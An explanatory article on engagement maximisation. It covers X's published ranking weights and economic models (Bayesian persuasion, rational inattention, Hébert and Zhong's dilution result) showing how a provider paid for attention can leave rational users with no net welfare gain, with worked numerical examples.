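# Engagement maximisation and user welfare: when a provider's metric shapes the information people receive

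## Engagement, welfare and the value of information

Engagement maximisation means choosing what people see to get as many clicks, replies or minutes of attention from them as possible. Social networks, video sites and news apps do it with software that ranks content separately for each person. Economists study it as a conflict of interest between a provider, who decides what information to show, and a user, who decides when to stop receiving it. The provider earns from engagement, while the user cares about their own welfare, which is much harder to measure than engagement. Content that raises engagement may do little for welfare or even lower it.

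### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking code, so outsiders can see much of how it ranks posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from others. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged by safety checks, and the last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

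For each post, the models estimate the probability that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and ranks posts with higher totals nearer the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the main weights from the 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

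Suppose a post has a 2% chance of drawing a reply from the user, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.33. A joke with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 30% scores about 0.27 and ranks lower. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If only that weight changes, the first post scores 0.16 and the joke about 0.23, so the joke ranks higher, even though the user's tastes and the predictions are the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes.

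In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that most major platforms use algorithms of this kind. He welcomed the high weight that Twitter's formula put on negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", and the apparent absence of any weight on how long a user pauses over a post. He argued that ranking by pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The platform has since added viewing time to the formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of the August 2026 code, puts its weight at 0.004 per predicted second. A predicted minute of viewing therefore adds 0.24, a little under half of the 0.5 added by a like that is predicted with certainty.

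These numbers change often. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026. Outsiders also can't be sure which values are in use, because X can override some of the published defaults in production, as Bekavac and Mayer point out.

Providers usually want engagement because of advertising. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Pinterest cost nothing to use and earn their money by showing advertisements, so a user who leaves early sees fewer of them. Hébert and Zhong (2026) point out in *Engagement Maximization* that users might leave satisfied if a provider gave them its most useful content at once, but that nobody would use a provider they expected never to be useful.

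### What counts as being better off

Users can leave a provider or never start using it, which limits how badly it can treat them. User surplus is what the user gains from the provider beyond what they would have had without it. For example, someone choosing a phone might make a choice worth 5 units to them without the provider. After an hour of its video reviews, they make a choice worth 8, but the hour was worth 2, so their surplus is 1. The participation constraint is the condition that the user expects a surplus of at least zero, since otherwise they would do better to stay away. This is a weak protection because a surplus of exactly zero satisfies it, and that is all a fully rational user gets in Hébert and Zhong's model.

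This measure uses one standard of welfare, the value of better decisions minus the time spent reaching them. It suits formal models because it puts both on a single scale. It also assumes that users stop watching when stopping is best for them, which may not hold for people who stay on their phones late into the night.

A different standard is what the user would choose for themselves on calm consideration. Researchers need it when they think people act against their own wishes, as in the model by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. By this standard, an hour of viewing can count as a loss even though the user chose every minute of it. It is hard to find out what the reflective self wants, since the clicks may come from the impulsive self.

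Surveys are a more direct method, and they use a separate standard, stated satisfaction, which is whether users say they liked a post or feel content with their time on a site. Li and Gao cite an audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), which found that the platform's timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. Such answers provide evidence that clicks can't, though they depend on how and when users are asked.

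An hour spent watching videos can be good for a user by one standard and bad by another. Our phone buyer may end up with a better phone, wish they had gone to bed, and still give the videos five stars. A finding that users are "better off" therefore means little unless readers know which standard the researchers used.

### Beliefs and a two-way choice

The formal models mostly use the first standard, and they start from the user's beliefs, expressed as probabilities. The prior is the probability the user holds before receiving some information, and the posterior is the probability they hold afterwards.

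In a simple example from Hébert and Zhong, the state of the world is either left or right, and the user thinks the two equally likely. The user must choose left or right, which could stand for two phones, only one of which will suit. A choice that matches the state is worth 1, and a choice that doesn't is worth −1. With no information the user can only guess, which is worth 0 on average. With full knowledge the choice is worth 1. With partial information, a user who gives probability *p* to the likelier state and chooses accordingly can expect *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At a belief of 0.73, that is 0.46.

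The user might reach 0.73 by hearing a reviewer recommend left, if the reviewer is right 73% of the time whichever state is true. Under Bayes' rule, the user multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of hearing "left" in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, this gives 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 for left and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for right. These total 0.5, so the posterior for left is 0.365 / 0.5 = 0.73. If the reviewer had recommended right, the posterior for left would have been 0.27.

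Before reading the review, the user considers each recommendation equally likely, so the average of the two possible posteriors is 0.5, the same as the prior. For a user who updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the information arises, the expected posterior always equals the prior. If the user expected tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident, they would have reason to be more confident today. The provider therefore can't push such a user's beliefs in a chosen direction on average, however it releases information. It can still decide which subject the user learns about, how far beliefs move, and whether they move in small steps or in one jump.

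The value of information is the expected improvement in the user's decision. The review is worth 0.46, since it raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.46. Accurate information can be worth nothing. Suppose a user already gives left a probability of 0.9, and a report will move that to 0.8 or 1.0 with equal chances. They will choose left either way. Their expected payoff is 0.8 before the report and still 0.8 afterwards, the average of 0.6 and 1.0. For a user who cares only about the decision, information has value only if it might change the choice. Hébert and Zhong's mathematics also applies to people who want to know things for their own sake.

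### Entropy and rational inattention

So far the example has ignored the effort of taking in the review. To account for it, the models need a measure of how much information the review contains, and they usually start with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from communication theory. For two states with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. At a belief of 0.5 this equals ln 2, or about 0.69, its maximum for two states. At 0.73 it is 0.73 × 0.315 + 0.27 × 1.309, or about 0.58, and at certainty it is zero. The review therefore removes about 0.11 of the initial 0.69 units of uncertainty, or roughly a sixth, although it provides nearly half the value of knowing everything.

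The economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention treats attention as a scarce resource that people spend sensibly. Herbert Simon had made the underlying observation in 1971 that where information is abundant, most of its cost falls on the person receiving it (quoted in Bloedel and Segal, 2019, *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*). In Sims's approach, a person can learn about anything, but learning uses up attention in proportion to the expected fall in entropy, so they choose to stop short of certainty. Hébert and Zhong model this by giving the user an attention capacity, which is the maximum rate at which they can process information, and a cost for each unit of time before they decide. In their example, the capacity is 1 unit of entropy per unit of time, and each unit of time costs 2. The table uses these values to show what different levels of confidence are worth to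 a user who starts at 0.5 and learns at full capacity.

| Belief reached in the likelier state | Entropy left | Expected payoff from the choice | Expected time | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

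Full knowledge would leave this user worse off than a blind guess, because it takes too long to acquire. The user does best to stop when *p* reaches e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Raising *p* increases the expected payoff at a constant rate of 2, while the loss from time spent rises at a rate of 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The two rates are equal when the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. This stopping point is the user-optimal benchmark for the example, the amount of information the user would choose if they controlled the flow.

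### Bayesian persuasion

In practice, someone else usually controls the information a user receives, and may have their own aims. Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, is the theory of how far a provider can steer a rational user just by choosing what information to generate. The provider commits in advance to a rule for releasing information, and the user knows the rule. For example, an online shop might sell a product that suits 30% of its customers. The customers can't tell whether it suits them, and they buy only if they think the chance is at least 50%. If the shop reveals nothing, nobody buys. If it tells everyone the truth, 30% buy. But if it commits to recommending the product to every customer it suits and to three in seven of those it doesn't, 60% of customers get a recommendation, and the product suits half of them. Each of these customers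 concludes that the chance is 50%, and buys. The shop sells twice as much as it would by telling everyone the truth, even though customers know its rule. The customers gain nothing, because at 50% buying and not buying are equally good for them. This result depends on the shop's commitment. If it could change the rule later, it would recommend the product to everybody, and customers would learn nothing from its recommendations.

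Bloedel and Segal combine the two theories in a model where a provider designs a message and a user must use limited attention to take it in. When the two want the same outcome, the provider may do best with a simple message that directs the user's attention to what matters, such as an executive summary instead of the full file. When their interests diverge, the provider can gain from sending more detail, because an inattentive user makes mistakes that the provider can exploit.

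In both of these persuasion models, the provider may care which option the user finally picks. In Hébert and Zhong's model, the provider is indifferent to that choice and earns only from the attention the user gives before making it.

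## Why a rational user can end up with no gain

Hébert and Zhong prove that, in their model, the provider that gets the most engagement leaves its users exactly as well off as if they had never opened the app. This happens even though the provider doesn't care which phone a user buys, and so has no reason to push the wrong one, and must offer something useful to attract users at all. The users make no mistakes. They know how the provider chooses what to show, they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they can leave whenever they like. Welfare in this model means the value of the user's final decision minus the value of the time spent reaching it.

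### What each side wants

The user starts with a prior and receives information from the provider over time. At each moment they can stop and make their choice, or continue at a cost of κ (kappa) per unit of time. In the 2022 version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong describe this cost as the value of whatever else the user could be doing, minus any enjoyment they get from the app. If the user ends up with no gain, that result already includes their enjoyment.

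The user stops after time τ (tau) with belief q, and then expects a payoff of û(q) from their best choice. They choose when to stop so as to maximise the expected value E[û(q) − κτ]. In the phone example, û(q) is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the more likely state.

A function H(q) measures how certain the user is, and its expected rise per unit of time can't exceed the user's attention capacity, χ. In the phone example, H is minus the Shannon entropy. Other choices of H would make some subjects easier to absorb than others.

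The provider chooses everything the user sees. It aims to maximise E[G(q) − G(prior)], where G measures the engagement it earns from. In the simplest case, G = H, the provider profits from whatever the user takes in, on any subject. It always uses the user's full capacity in this case, so it also maximises the time they spend. Other choices of G change what the user learns about, but the user still gains nothing.

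### How much the provider can take

Two inequalities hold for any plan the provider might use. The first is the participation constraint, with the cost of time written out:

κE[τ] ≤ E[û(q) − û(prior)]

And the user can't absorb more than their capacity allows in that time:

E[H(q) − H(prior)] ≤ χE[τ]

Multiplying the second inequality by κ/χ puts κE[τ] on its right-hand side, so the two join up:

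(κ/χ) E[H(q) − H(prior)] ≤ E[û(q) − û(prior)]

The left side is the least time the user can spend to get their information, and the right side is the value of that information to them. Time is no longer a variable, so the provider's problem is now to choose the beliefs the user will leave with.

The provider's best plan leaves the user no surplus. Hébert and Zhong assume that the provider benefits from engagement and that its ideal plan would leave the user worse off than not engaging. When G = H, the ideal plan is full disclosure, which in the phone example would leave the user 0.39 worse off than a blind guess. Suppose another plan left the user some surplus. The provider could switch from it to full disclosure with a small probability. Engagement would rise on average, and if the probability were small enough, the user would still think it worth starting, so the original plan can't have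 been the best one.

For example, the provider might begin with the signal the user would choose for themselves, which takes 0.11 units of time and leaves a surplus of 0.24. If it switches to full disclosure 38% of the time, the surplus falls to roughly zero and the average time rises to 0.33. The provider can hold the user's attention even longer with a signal of the same high accuracy every time, because the last steps towards certainty use a lot of attention and add little to the decision.

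The argument so far covers only the user's decision to start. A user who starts might still leave halfway, and the provider would then get less than the inequality permits. The provider therefore needs to release the information so that leaving is never better for the user than continuing.

### Dilution

Hébert and Zhong's answer is dilution, which means sending a highly informative signal rarely, with nothing useful in between. The provider settles on the beliefs it wants the user to leave with and prepares one signal that will take them there in a single jump. It sends the signal at a random moment, with the same chance in every short interval. The average number of signals per unit of time is

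α = χ / E[H(q) − H(prior)]

which is as often as the user's capacity allows. A signal that carries twice as much information arrives half as often.

On a video app, the phone buyer might scroll through unrelated clips until, at an unpredictable point, a thorough comparison of the two phones appears. The app could instead have shown many short clips that each helped a little. In the 2022 version, Hébert and Zhong describe this as a choice between depth and breadth, and the provider prefers depth because the user has to wait longer for it.

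The phone example shows how far the provider can go. The user's starting belief is 0.5, κ is 2 and χ is 1. Entropy is measured in nats (using natural logarithms). A signal that recommends a phone and is right with probability *p* improves the decision by 2*p* − 1. It removes ln 2 − h(*p*) nats of uncertainty, where h(*p*) is the entropy that remains. Because χ is 1, the average wait equals that same number, and waiting reduces the user's payoff by twice that number.

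A user who could pick the signal would choose the benchmark from the previous section, which is right 73.1% of the time and leaves them with 0.240.

The provider instead makes the signal more accurate, and so rarer, until the cost of waiting equals the value of the signal:

2*p* − 1 = 2(ln 2 − h(*p*))

The solution with an informative signal is *p* ≈ 0.924. The entropy remaining at that belief is 0.924 × 0.079 + 0.076 × 2.577, or about 0.269. The signal therefore removes 0.693 − 0.269 = 0.424 nats, which takes 0.424 units of time on average. Waiting that long lowers the user's payoff by 0.848, and the better decision raises it by 2 × 0.924 − 1, which is also 0.848, so the user has no net gain. The table also includes a signal from the 2022 version that stops just short of this point.

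| Signal | How often it is right | Signals per unit of time | Average wait | Cost of waiting | Value to the decision | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own choice | 73.1% | 9.01 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.462 | 0.240 |
| Nearly the provider's best | 91.6% | 2.47 | 0.404 | 0.808 | 0.832 | 0.023 |
| Provider's best | 92.4% | 2.36 | 0.424 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0 |

The provider holds the user's attention for almost four times as long as the user would have chosen.

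### Why the freedom to leave does not help

Under dilution, a user who can leave at any time still can't do better than this, even by giving the app a few minutes and leaving if nothing useful appears. Until a signal arrives, the user has learned nothing, so their belief is still 0.5 and the chance of a signal in the next minute is the same as it was in the first. Since the user's prospects are the same as at the start, staying is worthwhile if starting was.

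Signals arrive at an average rate of 2.36 per unit of time, and each is worth 0.848, so the expected benefit per unit of time is 2.36 × 0.848 = 2. The user also loses 2 per unit of time by waiting, so their expected surplus is zero whether they plan to stop after any given time or stay to the end. The signal the user would have chosen arrives at a rate of 9.01 and is worth 0.462, which gives an expected benefit of about 4.2 per unit of time, more than twice the loss from waiting.

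The zero gain is an average across users. These random waits vary a lot, and about 37% of users wait longer than the mean of 0.424. Those users lose more in time than the signal is worth, while the other 63% gain overall. One user in twenty waits more than three times the mean. These users would have done better never to start, but leaving would not recover the time they have lost, so it has no bearing on whether the next minute is worth spending.

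In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) find the same trap in a model of advertising breaks. The user watches an advertisement in the hope of getting an answer when it ends, but sometimes another advertisement follows instead. The user is then again indifferent between watching and leaving, even though they might have been better off never starting.

Ignoring part of what the provider sends doesn't help either. Hébert and Zhong show in the 2022 version that a user who stays but ignores some of the information still spends the time and learns less from it.

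The result assumes that a user who is exactly indifferent stays, though such a user might just as well leave. The provider can avoid relying on this assumption by using the 91.6% signal in the table. Users then strictly prefer to stay, and the provider loses less than 5% of its viewing time.

A constant cost of time is also unrealistic, since most people tire of an app the longer they use it. The 2022 version includes a case where the cost rises for a while and then levels off. If the problem is symmetric between the states, as the phone choice is, the provider still uses rare signals and leaves the user with no surplus from some point on. The signals become less accurate as the cost rises, so users who wait longest get the worst advice.

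The arrangement is wasteful because it takes users' time instead of their money. If the provider could charge money, it would send the 73.1% signal and ask up to 0.24 for it. A seller with no rivals would take the whole gain, so the user would still be no better off, but they would finish in about a quarter of the time. Hébert and Zhong made this point in 2022 to explain why free platforms might offer a different kind of information from publishers that charge.

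Hébert and Zhong also emphasised the zero surplus in the 2022 version of their paper. Its abstract states that engagement maximisation minimises the user's welfare, and "welfare minimization" comes first in its list of results. The abstract of the version that *Theoretical Economics* accepted in March 2026 no longer mentions the result and covers dilution, the effect of the engagement measure, and what happens when the provider can't commit to a plan. Hébert and Zhong have not withdrawn the result, which follows directly from the main theorem. It now covers more cases, because the provider in the 2022 version earned from all the information a user took in, while the provider in the accepted version may earn from only some of it.

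### More certain than they would choose to be

The phone buyer would have stopped at a belief of 0.73, but the provider takes them to 0.92. Hébert and Zhong show that, in general, users' final beliefs with the provider lie outside the range spanned by the beliefs at which they would stop if they controlled the flow of information. In the example, that range runs from 0.27 to 0.73, and users finish at 0.08 or 0.92. The result holds under some mild conditions, including that the user wanted some information to begin with and would have stopped short of certainty.

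A rational user can end up with no gain because the provider solves almost the same problem as the user, but with a smaller penalty on information. A user in control would maximise the expected value of û(q) − (κ/χ)H(q). The provider's best plan maximises û(q) − (κ/χ)H(q) + λG(q), where λ (lambda) is the weight on engagement that leaves the user with exactly zero gain. When G = H, the extra term reduces the penalty on information. In the phone example, λ is about 1.20, which lowers the penalty per nat from 2 to 0.80. The provider therefore picks the signal that a much more patient user would want, one who loses 0.80 per unit of time, and gives it to a user who loses 2.

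Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" of recommendation algorithms, in which people see more and more about less and less. The comparison holds for depth and narrowness, but not if falling into a rabbit hole means coming to believe false things, because users in this model are right as often as they think they are. Among those who finish 92% sure, 92% have picked the phone that suits them. Only 8% choose wrongly, compared with 27% if users had controlled the flow.

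When all engagement benefits the provider, it makes the user's decision as good as it can. The two sides of the combined inequality are equal under the provider's best plan, so engagement is proportional to the value of the decision. To get the most attention, the provider must give the most valuable advice for which the user is still willing to wait, and the waiting is the only harm to the user. Hébert and Zhong also consider a teacher who tries to hold the attention of students who care only about passing a test. The students learn more than they would have chosen to and, by their own reckoning, gain nothing, but few people would call this a scandal.

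The 2022 version called these extreme beliefs "belief polarization", a phrase that can also mislead. Suppose two users face the same question and get separate signals. Under the provider's plan, their beliefs differ only 14% of the time, instead of 39% if each had controlled the flow of information, because both are more likely to have found the truth. When their beliefs do differ, the gap is 0.85 instead of 0.46.

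The model does not explain misinformation, because the provider gains nothing from a false belief as such, and users know how it selects information and allow for that. An account of how feeds spread falsehoods has to drop one of these assumptions. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) provides part of such an account by dropping a different assumption, allowing the user and the provider to disagree about the odds from the start. The provider then often does best by first releasing news that would confirm what the user already leans towards. It gives up little by promising such news, because it thinks the news is less likely to arrive than the user does.

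In one of their examples, some users lean towards a certain state and others lean against it, and users sometimes quit for unrelated reasons. When the state turns out to be true, about 70% of those who leaned towards it leave knowing that it is true, compared with 30% of those who leaned against it. The second group tended to leave before the unwelcome news reached them, although the provider told nobody anything false.

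### How much depends on the assumptions

The user can end up with no gain even without the capacity limit. In that case, the phone buyer would ideally learn the truth at once, for a surplus of 1. The provider would still reveal the whole truth, but at a random moment, after half a unit of time on average. The wait would wipe out that surplus, a loss of 1 compared with 0.24 when capacity is limited. Hébert and Zhong note that several models without the limit, including Koh and Sanguanmoo's, also leave users with as little as possible. The result on extreme beliefs does depend on the limit. When information takes no effort to absorb, users already want certainty, so the provider can't make their beliefs more extreme.

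The zero gain also depends on users valuing information correctly. Hébert and Zhong observed in 2022 that the mathematics doesn't require this, since û could equally describe a user's mistaken idea of what the information is worth. The provider then takes everything the user thinks they are gaining. If the choice of phone matters only half as much as the buyer believes, the signal is worth 0.42 to them but the wait still lowers their welfare by 0.85, so they end up 0.42 worse off than if they had guessed.

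Two assumptions heavily favour the provider, and the 2022 version describes them as the state that platforms are aiming for with unlimited data and computing power. One is that the provider knows the user's preferences perfectly. Suppose instead that half of all users are more impatient, with a κ of 2.5, and the provider can't tell which. The 92.4% signal would drive the impatient users away, because they would lose 1.06 by waiting and gain only 0.85 from the signal. If everyone must get the same signal, the most accurate one that keeps them all is right about 86% of the time and takes 0.29 units. The provider prefers this to holding only the patient half for 0.42 units, which would average 0.21 per user. The patient users now lose 0.58 by waiting and gain 0.72 from the signal, which leaves them a surplus of 0.14.

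Economists call such a gain an information rent, a benefit people get because someone else can't see what they would accept. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that deals with both viewers and creators. Because the platform can't observe their types, it has to leave information rents to both groups, which limits how much it can extract through advertising.

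Privacy that hides users' beliefs saves them time but leaves them worse informed. Saeedi and colleagues compare a feed that fits each user's beliefs with a source that shows everyone the same thing, like a newspaper. The common source has to release information faster because it can't keep every reader at the point where they are easiest to hold. It also lets some readers go before they know the truth, which the provider of a personalised feed never chooses to do. In their example, only about 25% of the users who leaned against the true state learn it from the common source, and around 60% still strongly believe in the wrong one.

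The other generous assumption is that the provider controls the whole flow of information. Without the provider, the phone buyer can only guess. Suppose they could get advice from a friend that was worth 0.10 after allowing for the time it took. The provider would then have to match it. Its best signal would be right about 88% of the time and take 0.33 units on average, and the buyer would end up 0.10 better off than by guessing. Their surplus from the provider would still be zero, since the friend could have given them as much. A user with zero surplus can therefore be doing well or badly, depending on what else is available. Real users of a feed also have search engines and shops, and the model doesn't cover a user who sees half an answer in one app and looks up the rest in another.

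Finally, the provider must be able to make beliefs jump. The capacity limit applies to the expected flow of information, so one rare signal can carry 0.424 nats in an instant. When a person reads a long comparison of two phones over several minutes, their belief may instead climb gradually. They would then stop reading when it reached 0.73, because continuing until they were 92% sure would improve their decision by a further 0.39 on average but take time worth 0.63 to them. Hébert and Zhong show that if beliefs can only move continuously and there are just two states, the provider can do no better than give users the information they would have chosen for themselves, so the phone buyer keeps the full 0.24.

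## How the metric shapes what the user is told and when

The provider in the phone example earned from everything the user took in, but many providers earn from only part of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that advertisers typically pay platforms per view or per click. A platform that earns from clicks on advertisements gets nothing while a user compares phones. What a provider earns from affects what it shows and when, but has much less effect on the user's surplus, which stays at zero in most of these models.

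### Useful content and advertisements

Hébert and Zhong divide what a user could learn into a useful subject and an irrelevant one. For the phone buyer, the irrelevant subject might be which of two pairs of headphones sounds better. The buyer doesn't want headphones and learns nothing about phones from the comparison. Both subjects use the same attention capacity, and each unit of time still lowers the buyer's payoff by 2.

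In one of Hébert and Zhong's two leading cases, all engagement is profitable. A platform might, for example, show advertisements in proportion to the content a user views, without checking whether anyone notices them. This provider earns the same from a minute on headphones as from a minute on phones, but only the phones give the buyer a reason to stay. It therefore does better by never mentioning headphones and putting all of the time into more accurate phone advice. Hébert and Zhong call the result "narrow but deep".

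In the other case, the provider earns only from the irrelevant subject, as when its revenue comes from clicks on advertisements. It can't show headphones alone, because the buyer would leave. Hébert and Zhong prove that the provider adds exactly the phone advice the buyer would have chosen. In the example, this is the signal that is right 73.1% of the time, which takes 0.11 units of time and leaves the buyer a surplus of 0.24. Each further unit of time reduces that surplus by 2, so the provider shows 0.12 units of headphones, which uses up the whole surplus.

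The table shows why the provider doesn't offer better or worse phone advice. In every row, it adds as much headphone content as the buyer will put up with, so the buyer's surplus is always zero.

| How often the phone advice is right | Time on phones | Time on headphones | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
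| 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Time on headphones peaks at 73.1% because that advice leaves the largest surplus to use up. Total time rises with each row of the table because a buyer will give up more time for better advice. A provider that earns from all attention therefore chooses the advice in the bottom row.

The buyer is equally well off with either provider when the time spent is subtracted from the value of the decision. The provider that earns from clicks takes a little over half as much time as the other, but its users choose the wrong phone in 27% of cases, compared with 8%. Someone who preferred platforms with less screen time would therefore choose the one that leaves its users less well informed.

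Most real platforms fall somewhere in between, and the same arithmetic covers them. If attention to phones earns the provider half as much as attention to headphones, the advice that is best for the provider is right 88% of the time and comes with about 0.05 units of headphone content. Once attention to phones earns about 60% as much, the headphone content disappears. In this example, useful content can displace advertising even when it earns less. The buyer still gains nothing, because the time goes into advice more accurate than they wanted.

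The exact match with the user's own choice depends on assuming that the subjects are unrelated and that entropy measures the effort of learning. Under these assumptions, the provider's problem splits into one problem for each subject, connected only by the user's limited patience. Hébert and Zhong also assume that users take in the irrelevant material along with the rest. Users gain nothing by ignoring it, but the provider would earn nothing from any who did. They therefore have in mind clickbait and "stealth marketing", where users can't easily tell an advertisement from the content they came for.

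### The same distortion in a classroom

Both cases also apply to Hébert and Zhong's teacher, whose students care only about a test set by somebody else. A teacher who values all learning is like the provider that earns from all attention. With the phone example's numbers, the students get a test question right 92% of the time and learn nothing outside the test. This teacher ends up teaching to the test because the students keep listening only for material that is on it.

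A teacher who values only untested material gives students exactly the preparation they want and uses the rest of the time they are willing to spend on other material. The students get the test question right 73% of the time and could answer a similar question that isn't on the test about 74% of the time.

The mathematics is the same for the headphones and the extra lessons. But parents, and perhaps the students' older selves, would count the extra learning as a benefit, while few people would say this about the headphones. Whether the distortion is harmful therefore depends on a standard of welfare from outside the model.

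### Shops that earn by the click

Online shops decide how much each product page reveals. Amazon limits the length of product titles, allows up to five bullet points and summarises customer reviews with AI. It also earns advertising revenue when shoppers click, as does the review site Yelp. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, ask what a platform would put on its pages to influence which ones people visit.

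In their model, a shopper opens product pages one at a time, in any order, and each page has a cost to open. A page gives some information about whether the product suits them. The shopper must eventually buy one of the products they have looked at. The shopper's best strategy is to open the most promising page first and to stop once the best product so far is better than anything they could expect from opening another page.

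Suppose a shop lists ten products, each with a 50% chance of suiting the shopper. A suitable product is worth 1, an unsuitable one 0, and each page the shopper opens subtracts 0.1. If every page shows whether its product is suitable, the shopper opens two pages on average, almost always finds a suitable product, and ends up with about 0.80 on average. If the pages reveal nothing, the shopper opens one, buys that product, and ends up with an average of 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.40.

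The design that gets the most clicks lies between these extremes. One page in six shows that the product will suit the shopper. The other five are discouraging and lower the chance from 50% to 40%. A shopper who has seen only discouraging pages can buy something with a 40% chance of suiting them or open another page. Another page has a one in six chance of raising their payoff by 0.6, so its expected gain is 0.1, the same as the cost of opening it. If shoppers continue whenever they are indifferent, they open about five pages on average. About 90% end up with a suitable product, but their average payoff after search costs is only 0.40, the same as with no information.

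This design is close to dilution, because most pages barely help and only a rare one is decisive. Sato and Shirakawa show that the same design is best for any goal that depends only on which pages people open. If one seller pays more per click, the platform can steer shoppers to that seller first without changing the pages, since shoppers don't mind which order they follow. Where clicks on each product have a fixed price, the platform can also change the pages slightly so that shoppers strictly prefer the pattern of clicks it wants.

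Many platforms also take a commission on sales. Sato and Shirakawa find that the conclusion still holds if the products are equally attractive before the search, after allowing for the effort of opening their pages. A single design still supports every possible combination of visits and purchases, and it still leaves shoppers with the payoff they would get with no information. Commission does affect which seller makes the sale. In the example, 16% of shoppers find no sure match on any of the ten pages and don't care which product they settle for, so the platform can direct them to the one with the highest commission. The model leaves out shoppers who give up and buy nothing. Losing commission this way would give a platform a reason to be more helpful.

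If sellers compete on price and shoppers see the prices before they search, this design pushes prices down to cost. A seller who charged even slightly more than the others would get no visits, because shoppers would always have a cheaper page that was at least as promising. Sellers then make no profit, and Sato and Shirakawa note that the lower prices may compensate shoppers for the poorer information.

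### A provider that means well

Providers may hold information back even when they earn nothing from attention. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) studies a provider that wants the user to make good decisions but ignores the effort this takes. For example, a doctor might care only whether a patient chooses the right treatment, not how long the patient spends reading leaflets. The user can ignore any part of what the provider offers.

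When there are only two possible states, this provider should always reveal everything. In the phone example, it would make all the facts available, and the buyer would stop at 73%. The only thing to learn is which phone is better, so the buyer can't focus on the wrong question.

Lipnowski and colleagues describe an exam in which the correct answer to each question is one of three states, "true", "false" or "uncertain". The student answers with a number from −1 (false) to 1 (true), with 0 for uncertain, and loses marks equal to the square of the error. Learning takes more effort the further it moves the student's beliefs.

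If the three answers are equally likely and the cost parameter is 1, a student with access to everything learns only which way each answer leans. They end up thinking, for example, that an answer is true with probability 2/3 and uncertain with probability 1/3, and they lose 0.22 marks per question on average. The teacher can reduce this loss by revealing less. If the lesson only separates the answers that are definitely true from all the others, the student has one distinction to learn, learns it fully, and loses 0.17 marks per question.

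The best lesson changes with the cost of attention:

| Cost parameter | What the teacher does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveals everything |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Presents some true and false answers as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Groups all the uncertain answers with the false ones, or all of them with the true ones |
| 1.5 to 2 | Divides the uncertain answers between true and false |
| Above 2 | Can't get the student to learn anything |

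Lipnowski and colleagues call the second row downplaying and the third and fourth exaggerating. Downplaying causes rare but large mistakes, because the student sometimes treats a clear answer as uncertain. Exaggerating causes smaller mistakes more often.

When the teacher withholds information, the student gets better marks but is worse off once effort is counted. At an attention cost of 1, the total of marks lost and effort rises from 0.44 to 0.50 per question. A student with access to everything could study in the way the teacher imposes, but chooses not to. A well-intentioned provider can therefore leave users worse off than if they chose for themselves, at least if welfare includes the effort of paying attention. The student still benefits from the lesson, since without one they would lose 0.67 marks per question.

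### Silence, then an answer

The provider also chooses when to release information, which is easiest to see when attention capacity is unlimited. The truth is then worth 1 to the phone buyer, who will wait 0.5 units for it on average, as in the previous section. Many release schedules have this average wait, and all of them leave the buyer with no net benefit, so the provider can choose whichever it prefers.

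Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best schedules divide time into blocks. The user learns nothing during a block. When it ends, the provider either reveals the whole truth or starts another block. The chance of learning the truth must make up for the wait. The phone buyer loses 0.2 by waiting through a block of 0.1 units, so the chance that the provider reveals the truth at the end must be at least 20%. After a block of 0.5 units, the provider must be certain to reveal it. The advertising breaks in the previous section are blocks.

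The best block length for the provider depends on whether each extra minute is worth more or less to it than the one before. If each minute is worth less, perhaps because the user has already seen the best-paying advertisements, the provider's value of time is concave. It then prefers a predictable wait and releases the truth after exactly 0.5 units of time. If each minute is worth more, the value is convex, and the provider prefers waits that vary as much as possible. It then releases the truth at a random time, with a constant chance at every moment.

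For example, if the provider's value grows with the square root of viewing time, it gets 0.71 from a fixed date and 0.63 from random release. If its value grows with the square of viewing time, it gets 0.25 from a fixed date and 0.50 from random release.

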